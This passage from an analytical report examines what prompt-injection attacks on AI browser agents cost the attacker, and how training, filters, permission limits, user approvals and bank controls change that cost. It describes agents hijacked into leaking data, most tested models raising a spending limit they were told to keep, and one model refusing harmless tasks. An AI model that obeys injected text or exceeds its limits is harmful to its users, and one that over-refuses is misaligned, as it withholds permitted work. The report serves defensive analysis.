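Quick blocking means an attacker needs more replacement injections each month, and training makes each one more expensive to find. Neither company's account quantifies either effect, so the best evidence comes from experiments on particular defences.

### Why a near-zero success rate can mislead

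Researchers have often tested defences by replaying a fixed set of known injections. A defence can pass this static test and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted to beat that particular defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks using adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On AgentDojo's simulated tasks, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a training method, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. If every attack would have succeeded without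 the fourth filter, it multiplies the attacker's cost per success by about 1.4 (1/0.71).

However, these results are weak evidence of how much a defence adds to the attacker's cost. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. They argue that nobody should call a defence truly secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day. But a thief might have to pay more for that day of computing than he could steal from the victims. A defence that made attacks a hundred times more expensive could therefore fail their test and still deter many thieves.

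In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker's budget against two training-based defences, StruQ and SecAlign. The budget was the amount of text, measured in tokens, that the attacker could add to the injected instruction. As it grew from 20 to 35 tokens, the success rate generally rose, peaking at 80%. But a few extra words cost an attacker almost nothing, so these results don't show how success grows with spending. The attacks also required full access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for hosted models such as Claude and GPT.

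The useful curve for attacker economics plots the share of targets an attacker can hijack against the money spent per target. A defence can make the attacker pay more for the same successes, protect some targets even from an attacker who spends the whole budget, or, at best, do both.

### How SecPO changes training

SecPO is a form of adversarial training that corrects two weaknesses of Meta-SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign trains models on simple, ready-made injections. SecPO uses a second language model to improve each injection over 240 attempts, then trains the defended model on the best version. The whole process took 18 hours on 16 powerful GPUs for a small model. Chen and colleagues then reused the finished injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight GPUs. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, training the larger model cost about $224.

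The other change concerns the standard by which training judges the model. For each page with an injection, training compares an answer that does the user's task with one that obeys the attacker. Let R be the odds that the model in training gives the first answer over the second, and R₀ the same odds for a reference model. The training process tries to reduce

loss = log(1 + (R₀ / R)^β),

where β is a positive constant, set to 0.1 in these experiments. The loss falls as R rises relative to R₀.

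Meta-SecAlign takes R₀ from the original, undefended model on the page with the injection. If the injection works on that model, R₀ is tiny, so a new model scores well after a modest improvement. SecPO takes R₀ from the original model on the same page without the injection. Suppose the original model favours the right answer by 100 to 1 on the clean page and the wrong answer by 100 to 1 on the injected page. A new model with even odds on the injected page is then 100 times better than Meta-SecAlign's reference but 100 times worse than SecPO's. SecPO therefore still gives the model a strong training signal to improve at a point where Meta-SecAlign's signal would have weakened.

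In one set of adaptive attacks on Qwen, the success rate was 93.7% with Meta-SecAlign. Training against stronger attacks reduced it to 60.9%, and adding the new reference reduced it to 13.3%. The trained model was about as useful as before, completing 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks compared with 89.7% for the undefended model.

### What a success costs once failures count

Chen and colleagues measured the attacker's costs in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using an automated search from *The Attacker Moves Second* with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The search hijacked Meta-SecAlign in 63 scenarios (78.8%) and SecPO in seven (8.8%). Successful attacks took an average of 109 attempts and cost $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 227 attempts and $34.90 against SecPO.

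On those averages, SecPO made a success about six times as expensive. But they leave out what the attacker spent on scenarios where no attempt worked. There were 17 such failures with Meta-SecAlign and 73 with SecPO, and each could have used all 800 attempts. Including them gives

expected cost per success = A + B × (1 − s) / s,

where s is the share of scenarios hijacked, A is the mean cost of a success and B is the mean cost of a failure.

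Chen and colleagues don't report B, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Successful attacks on SecPO cost about 15 cents per attempt, and at that rate 800 failed attempts would cost about $123. The expected cost per success is then $34.90 + $123 × 73/7, or about $1,320. The same calculation gives about $18 for Meta-SecAlign, so a success against SecPO is about 75 times as expensive as one against Meta-SecAlign.

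A sensible attacker would give up earlier on difficult scenarios. The median cost of the seven successes against SecPO was $13.20, so four of them cost that much or less. An attacker who stopped at $13.20 in every scenario would have spent at most $1,056 for four successes, or at most $264 each. This calculation doesn't depend on the estimate for failures, but a real attacker wouldn't know the best stopping point in advance.

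| Target | Scenarios hijacked, out of 80 | Mean cost of successful attacks | Estimated cost per success, including failures | Maximum cost per success when stopping at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, undefended | 65 | $0.88 | $7 | $1 |
| Qwen with Meta-SecAlign | 63 | $5.92 | $18 | $6 |
| Qwen with SecPO | 7 | $34.90 | $1,320 | $264 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | $8.64 | $341 | $23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | $2.68 | $6 | $2 |

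Meta-SecAlign raised the attacker's cost but protected only two of the 65 scenarios that the search hijacked without a defence. SecPO protected most of the scenarios for the full 800 attempts. Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against GPT-5.5 as against SecPO, but several of those that worked on GPT-5.5 were very cheap, so it would have been a much easier target for an attacker willing to give up quickly on one scenario and try another.

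Seven successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for SecPO's success rate runs from 3.6% to 17.2%, or about $3,300 to $630 per success if the other assumptions hold. The attacker in these tests knew the user's request, which a stranger usually wouldn't. But the agent's software also correctly labelled all untrusted text, which a real product might not do.

The attacker's cost also depends on the price of their own AI models. By the estimate above, the full search against SecPO cost about $9,200. Chen and colleagues released a version that uses cheaper models and can test all 80 scenarios for less than $200, even if every attack fails. They don't report how well it does against SecPO, but if it achieved the same seven successes, each would cost less than $29. Cheaper models could therefore cancel much of the cost that better training adds.

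### A stronger attacker for training

OpenAI has used the same approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models against one another. The attacker earned a reward for each valid hijack, and the defenders earned one for resisting hijacks and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest AI safety training run any developer had documented.

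The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, hijacked agents in more scenarios from the 2025 public contest than the human contestants did. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite with their own automated search. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while people succeeded in all of them.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a copy of the contest, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, even without OpenAI's other safeguards. None of the human contestants' original attacks worked when Wallace and colleagues replayed them. The model did less well on especially strong attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that the researchers had kept out of its training. It resisted from just over 50% to 89% of these attacks, depending on the test, although some of the apparent failures came from errors in the tests.

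Wallace and colleagues don't say what a successful attack on GPT-5.6 would cost. A 4% success rate suggests about 25 attempts per success, but that doesn't count the many times GPT-Red could test and revise each attack before submitting it, and criminals don't have GPT-Red.

The models have also improved since 2025. The search that Chen and colleagues used succeeded in 86% of scenarios against GPT-5.2, but in 11.3% against GPT-5.5. Starting with GPT-5.2, OpenAI trained its models against early versions of GPT-Red, which may explain part of the drop. GPT-5.5 also reasoned more before it acted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

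### What companies' tests say about browser agents

Anthropic gives the most detailed figures for browser agents. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives one success in 148. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 covers agents using simulated tools, not its Atlas browser. Gavish gives no rate for Google's products, so the Gemini figure below comes from Chen and colleagues.

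| Model | What the agent used | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 148 tests, extra safeguards off | 0.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | 200 attempts per scenario, extra safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | 200 attempts per scenario, extra safeguards on | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | Simulated tools | Average over GPT-Red's attempts, other safeguards off | below 4% |
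| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Simulated tools | Up to 800 attempts per scenario | 90% |

The two Opus 4.6 rows, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card, isolate the effect of extra safeguards. An attacker who spent the same amount on each scenario would get 78.6 successes without the safeguards for every 57.1 with them, so the safeguards raised the cost of each success by a factor of about 1.4. The best filter in the tests by Nasr and colleagues raised it by about the same factor.

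Newer models may do better than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues cite recent announcements of substantial progress from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The success rates in the last column depend on the test as much as on the model, so readers can't use them to rank the models. Opus 4.6 has a rate of 78.6% in one row of the table but 8.1% on DTaP, a benchmark of fixed injections in realistic tasks. Some tests count successful attempts, and others count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The attackers also differ in skill, in what they know about the agent and in whether they can revise an attack after it fails.

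Comparisons within one test are more informative than comparisons across tests. In Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. On another benchmark in Anthropic's card, the success rate with 100 attempts was 4.8% against Mythos Preview and up to 75.6% against Gemini models.

A result of zero also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all those an agent might face, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% and the test would still have a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks. Attackers look for the unusual cases that such a sample could miss.

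An agent can also lower the attack success rate by refusing to work. On DTaP, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 7.6% against the SecPO model. But Opus 5 completed only 58.2% of the users' tasks while under attack, compared with 74.5% for SecPO. On AgentDyn, which measures usefulness on tasks without injections, Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Opus 5 refusing harmless tasks. Users who find an agent too cautious may switch to one that is easier to hijack.

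### Do these defences make injections as expensive as exploits?

Filters and similar safeguards raised the measured cost per success only to about 1.4 times what it was without them. Training raised it far more. With SecPO, a success cost about 185 or 250 times as much as on the undefended model, depending on which of the two methods in the cost table is used. But the undefended cost was only $1 to $7, so a successful injection against SecPO still costs just $1,320 or $264, which is about 1/45 or 1/230 of the cost of the $60,000 exploit chain.

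The most robust commercial models may cost more to attack. No attack succeeded in any of Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios, a result that fits a true success rate of at most 2.3%. If a failed attack on each scenario cost $123, as estimated for SecPO, each success would cost about $5,200 at that rate and more at a lower one. Nobody has published what those tests cost, so this calculation shows only that a successful attack could still cost much less than an exploit.

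A higher fixed cost wouldn't stop a thief who can reach many people. In the earlier break-even example, a thief who reached a million people earned $989,000 with a $1,000 injection, and would still earn $980,000 if the injection cost $10,000.

Defences can reduce such a thief's profit more by lowering q, the chance that each attempt succeeds. In the same example, where the thief keeps only $10 per success, cutting q from 1% to 0.1% removed the whole profit. Training and filters can therefore make mass attacks unprofitable without making them expensive to develop.

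Static tests are useful because many thieves will copy a known injection. One standard text hijacked the undefended Qwen model in 26.9% of 949 AgentDojo cases and the SecPO version in none. Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and most injections that researchers have found on the web are crude. A thief who develops a new text that works on a defended model is harder to stop. Everyone who uses that model may be vulnerable to the same text until its provider responds.

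Better defences also seem to take more skill to attack, at least for the first attacker. In its original tests, SecAlign resisted almost every attack from a standard automated tool. Pandya and colleagues had to design a new tool around the internal structure of language models, which succeeded 57% of the time on one protected model and 75% on another. In a test with ten data-theft scenarios, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

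That skill is easier to pass on than the skill needed for a browser exploit. Pandya and colleagues published their code, as did Chen and colleagues, so later attackers can use it without repeating the research. XBOW's researchers still had to choose targets and redirect their agents while building a Chrome exploit chain.

AI companies can make such software less effective by training their models not to help with attacks. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to write injections, but some models from other developers agreed. They suggest defenders should keep access to the strongest attacking models and use them for training, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. The best openly available models are only some months behind the leading ones, so defenders would have to keep retraining to preserve their advantage.

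## Can limits on what agents may do make attacks unprofitable?

Training and filters make a working injection more expensive, but some injections still succeed. Developers can also limit what a hijacked agent can do, so that a successful attacker gains little. Such limits could make mass theft unprofitable even if injections stay cheap. But the strictest limits stop agents from doing much of what people want them for, and several others depend on users reading each request before they approve it.

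In the profit condition, a limit mainly lowers v, the amount an attacker keeps from each success. It can also lower q by reducing the chance that a hijacked agent reaches anything valuable. If ordinary software enforces the limit, an attacker needs a flaw in that software to restore v to its earlier level, and the cost of finding one adds to F.

Let w be what a limited agent yields and B the cost of getting past the limit. Paying B is worthwhile only if

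N × q × (v − w) > B.

Suppose a thief succeeds against 1% of the people he attacks and would keep $100 from each victim, but a limit cuts this to $2. If each attempt costs one cent, attacking a million people earns him $10,000 instead of $990,000, before fixed costs. If getting past the limit takes a $60,000 exploit chain, buying one is worthwhile only if he can attack more than about 61,000 people. The limit therefore protects the customers of a small bank better than the users of a popular agent. Getting past a limit can also cost far less than $60,000, as when Zenity got around Perplexity's first block on local files within days.

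### Keeping the agent out of the user's accounts

The simplest limit is to give the agent a browser without the user's login cookies, so that it starts out logged out of every website. OpenAI's Atlas browser had such a setting, which *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* calls logged-out mode. The agent used no existing cookies and logged in to accounts only with the user's specific approval. An injection could still steer the agent, but if the agent opened the user's email site, it would find only a login page.

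OpenAI planned to close its Atlas browser on 9 August 2026 and move its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). The app has a built-in browser, and agents can also use a cloud browser on OpenAI's servers. The built-in browser doesn't share the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The cloud browser is similarly separate and keeps its own cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

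Users can sign in to websites in both browsers, though, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that the cloud browser saves cookies to return to those accounts. Each login adds an account that a later injection might reach until the user clears the data. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* says ChatGPT can also work in the user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where they are already signed in. The user relies there on the confirmations and lists of allowed and blocked sites that OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes.

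OpenAI's pages don't say how many tasks fail without logins. Comparing public prices needs none, whereas answering email is impossible without one.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea into a rule for people who design agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input from untrusted sources.
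- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Data theft requires an agent that reads untrusted content an attacker can use to hijack it, has access to private data, and can send that data out. In Meta's examples, a web research agent can read any page and send requests anywhere, so it runs without the user's login data. A travel-booking agent uses both the web and the user's private details, so a person has to confirm every booking. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. For instance, it can browse freely, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens private files.

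The rule addresses only the worst results of an injection. A research agent without access to private data can still give its user false information or post spam. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a request without checking it. Meta reports no tests of how many tasks the rule prevents or how much it delays others.

### Limiting where the agent may go

Google's design for Chrome lets the agent work inside logged-in accounts but restricts which sites it can use for each task. Suppose a user who is logged in to an email account asks the agent to compare the price of a kettle at three shops. One shop's page contains a review that an attacker wrote to make the agent fetch the user's messages.

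In the design Parker describes, a gating function that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. It puts some on a read-only list and others on a list where the agent may also click and type. The three shops qualify, but the email site doesn't. The agent's planning model then reads the shops' pages, including the review.

If the model follows the instructions in the review and proposes opening the user's email, Chrome checks the new site with a variant of a separate model called the User Alignment Critic. This model sees a description of the proposed action but none of the page's text, so the review's text can't reach it directly. The critic should reject the action because email is unrelated to kettle prices. The planning model can then try another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Another check blocks the agent from opening web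 addresses that the model has written unless they are known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data.

An attacker who wants the email must therefore get a bad proposal past the critic or find a flaw in Chrome's enforcement. If attackers needed a software flaw, they would again face part of the fixed cost that protected browser users. But the critic is a language model and can make mistakes, so some attacks may succeed without one.

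The design also protects less against misuse of sites the task requires. A review comes from the same site as the shop's own text, so a list of permitted sites can't separate them. The attacker might get the agent to report a false price or put the wrong kettle in the basket. If the user had asked the agent to handle email, the list would have included the email site from the start.

In December 2025, Chrome enforced the list of sites where the agent could act, but not the planned list of sites it could only read. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding in early 2026 that Gemini in Chrome could read a page embedded from another site. Google said it would adjust the system to reduce unnecessary friction, but Parker gives no figures for lost tasks or added delay.

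### Writing the plan before reading the page

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and collaborators, prevents hostile text from determining an agent's actions. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request and is never given untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. CaMeL turns the privileged model's plan into a short program, which ordinary software then runs (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

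For the kettle, CaMeL's privileged model would write a plan before the agent opens any page. The plan would be to open the three shops' pages, have the quarantined model extract a price from each, sort the prices and show them to the user. The hostile review could make the quarantined model return a false price, but it couldn't add a step that opens the user's email. Chrome's design, by contrast, has to recognise and reject that step.

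Fixing the agent's steps in advance doesn't make the data in them safe. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a document to Bob and look up his address in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes could replace the address, and the agent would follow its plan but email the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the action. It can also ask the user about an address from an untrusted source.

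A sandbox that simply permits an agent to send email can't block individual messages based on the data they contain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected instruction could still leak secrets through a plausible message. CaMeL can refuse such a message because of its data, but someone has to write and update the policies for this, and a policy that is too permissive will let data out.

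Under both designs, the attacker can still lie about the kettle. A false low price could send the user to a dishonest shop, so v doesn't fall to zero. But the attacker earns only what a fake bargain brings in, and must also fool the user.

Planning in advance is harder for ordinary web browsing, because an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design by having the planner write branches for whatever the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for CaMeL on AgentDojo's simpler tasks.

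Of the 109 test tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without isolation, it completed 28% on the first attempt with isolation and 57% within five attempts. A user would get the higher rate only if something could pick out the successful attempt. With isolation, the agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens. The fixed plan blocked new instructions, but a misleading page could still make the agent choose the wrong branch of the plan and visit the attacker's site. The extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably stop this.

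If an agent remembers things between requests, hostile text from one task may influence a later one. *SPA* (2026) proposes keeping the labels on saved results so that the planner still can't read untrusted text in later tasks. In its tests, strict enforcement made agents less useful.

### Closing the way out

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is meant to stop data from leaving even if an injection takes control. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June, according to Willison (2026), who thought it looked very good.

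OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that replaces live web pages with saved copies and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. The setting also blocks some uses of connected apps. On company accounts, administrators choose which apps remain available, and an attacker could still steal data through a badly chosen app.

OpenAI doesn't promise that the setting will stop all data theft. An injection in a saved page or uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat, and it doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

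In the kettle comparison, the saved prices might be out of date, and ChatGPT couldn't visit the shops as an agent. OpenAI gives no figures for how much work users lose, but the mode removes the browser agent along with the risk, so it doesn't suit someone who wants that agent. It is better suited to a company or journalist whose secrets matter more than the convenience.

### What does user confirmation block?

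Most of these designs ask the user to approve some actions. Chrome's agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before it buys something or sends a message, or hands the last step to the user. Parker says model-based checks help decide when to ask, so the agent could fail to recognise an action that needs approval. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before it uses a website, but a user who approves a website has not necessarily approved everything the agent does there.

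Requiring the user to confirm payments can stop an unwanted one if the user notices it. But a hijacked agent can still give false advice, which may lead the user to approve a bad purchase.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted how many approvals agents would need. On WASP, a benchmark with imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, the user asked only for a comment or an upvote. An ordinary agent that sought permission for every consequential action still needed an average of 1.0 to 3.65 approvals, depending on the model and site.

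At three approvals per task and five tasks a day, a user would answer 5,475 requests a year. The user might have to spot one attacker's request after thousands of harmless ones. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on people who grow used to security warnings and stop considering them. CaMeL's designers warn of the same danger, and Willison adds that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. These are good reasons to expect habitual approval, but they don't measure how often people approve a hijacked agent's requests. In their AgentDojo tests, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would stop every attack.

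Attacks might stay profitable even if users are fairly careful. If users reject a share m of malicious requests, q falls to q × (1 − m). In the example with a 1% success rate, $100 kept per success and a running cost of one cent, users would have to reject 99% of the requests before the thief's expected margin fell to zero. If the thief keeps only $2 per success, rejecting half is enough. Asking users to confirm requests therefore works best alongside a limit that makes each theft less valuable.

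Users may also pay more attention to approval requests if they get fewer of them. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that hides untrusted text from its planner, as CaMeL does, and takes the security policy into account when planning. With one model, it cut the total approvals needed for completed AgentDojo tasks from about 48 to 17. It also completed 59% of all tasks with no approvals, compared with 24% for the ordinary agent.

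Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a whole document instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email with ten errands needs only one approval. But if the email is hostile, one careless click could allow all ten actions, so the user has to consider that request much more carefully.

### Limits outside the agent

Banks, shops and websites can reduce an attacker's income without relying on the agent to behave. Suppose a hijack would let a thief take an amount M, the bank limits the agent's spending to L, and the bank stops or recovers a share r of what the thief takes. Ignoring other cash-out costs, the thief keeps

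v = min(M, L) × (1 − r).

If M is $500, L is $50 and r is 80%, then v is $10. At a 1% success rate, the thief earns nine cents per person after the one-cent running cost. The thief only breaks even if the bank recovers 98%, or if it recovers 80% and cuts the limit to $5. A $5 limit would prevent most shopping, so fast recovery may be the better choice. The limit also has to cover total spending over a period, because a cap on single payments would not stop repeated $3 charges like the one in the fake licence scam.

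The bank or payment service has to enforce the spending limit. Telling an agent to spend no more than $50 gives little protection if the agent can raise the limit, as most models did in the Cornell Tech and Yale test. A separate card with a small balance would cap the loss even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, but it wouldn't protect the user's messages, or money in other accounts the agent can reach.

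Reversible payments help because they give the bank time to act after a mistake. The bank could also delay the first payment to a new recipient or ask for confirmation on a device the agent can't control. Account monitoring is harder because a hijacked agent's activity may look like the customer's. It would work better if agents identified themselves to banks and shops. Neither reversible payments nor monitoring helps much when the thief can get the money out in cryptocurrency.

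Removing hostile pages lowers N. If 100 agents read a page each day, an injection that costs $1,000 and earns 99 cents per agent takes about ten days to recover its cost. The thief loses money if the website removes the text after five days. A thief who can cheaply repost the same text elsewhere will keep going, so the provider should also block the wording and any sites it leads to. Hostile text in private emails is harder to remove because neither search engines nor outside researchers see it.

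Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much any of these controls reduces losses from hijacked agents, though banks can estimate what a payment delay costs in abandoned purchases.

### Who pays when an agent is hijacked?

The people who choose an agent's permissions don't necessarily bear the losses. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it warned users that attackers might break the browser's safeguards and impersonate users on logged-in sites, according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* advises users to enable only the apps they need, avoid sensitive logins and log out afterwards. OpenAI also puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some features, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. These warnings help careful users but leave much of the work of limiting access to people who may not understand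 what the agent can reach.

A company may also gain by making broad access easy. An agent that can use existing accounts completes more tasks with less effort, which makes people more likely to keep paying for it. When a site requires a login, ChatGPT's separate built-in browser may suggest using Chrome, where the user is already signed in. Switching is convenient but gives up the protection of the separate session.

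Whether a company chooses safer defaults may depend partly on who pays for theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permission earns the company $2 per user each year and causes an average of $5 in theft. If users, banks and shops bear all the theft, the company has a financial reason to keep the permission. If the company bears half, it loses 50 cents per user. A company also has to consider its reputation and how much the permission helps its users.

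Existing law shifts some losses away from users. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits customers' losses from unauthorised bank transfers and debit card payments. These rules are hard to apply to a hijacked agent, because the user authorised it to act but not to make that payment. A bank could argue that someone who gave an agent access to an account accepted the risk. If the user does get the money back, the bank or shop may bear the loss rather than the agent's developer.

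The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers liable when a defect injures someone, damages property or destroys personal data, but not for purely financial losses such as stolen money. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. It isn't clear when an injection would count as such a vulnerability, since it exploits the way language models normally read text. Customers also wouldn't learn from this reporting how often attacks on an agent succeed, which they would need to know to compare products.

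### Do strict limits make agents useless?

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that older tests make defences with fixed plans look better than they are, because only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. Real websites also contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before paying. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party.

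CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models tested. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can revise it, did better. The table compares these results with Prudentia's on WASP. All the figures come from tests with injections present, and WASP counts an attack as successful if it merely diverts the agent.

| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed without and with the design | Successful attacks without and with the design |
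|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 55.5%, 0% | 37.8%, 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | DRIFT | 55.5%, 27.1% | 37.8%, 0.8% |
| WASP's GitLab tasks, o4-mini | Prudentia | 64.6%, 72.9% | 25.0%, 0% |
| WASP's Reddit tasks, o4-mini | Prudentia | 36.1%, 63.9% | 52.8%, 0% |

Prudentia made the agent more useful on WASP because the injections no longer distracted it. Prudentia needed no approvals there, since an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without acting on anything other users have written. On AgentDyn, the agent has to act on what it finds, so a design that forbids that is bound to fail. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, which strict designs often rely on in unusual cases.

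The two benchmarks therefore cover opposite kinds of task, and neither measures how common each kind is in real use. Earlier tests fall between them. Kolluri and colleagues cite losses of up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo for designs of this type, but argue that the comparison is unfair because the strict agents worked without human approval, while ordinary agents would need constant approval to be equally safe. Foerster and colleagues expect better planning models to narrow the gap, because the quality of the planner mattered more in their tests than the quality of the model that operated the screen.

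Developers can restrict an agent more for some tasks than for others. An agent could compare prices in a logged-out session, then ask for access to one shop when the user decides to buy. It could follow a fixed plan for routine jobs and ask for approval when it has to depart from the plan. These requests would make the agent less convenient, but users wouldn't have to expose their email and bank accounts every time they compared prices.

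This could matter a lot to a thief who plants text on public pages. If agents have access to valuable accounts in only one task out of ten, and the thief can't tell which, q falls by 90%. That removes the whole profit in the earlier example, where the thief keeps $10 per success. An injection in an email avoids this problem because an agent that reads it already has access to the inbox.
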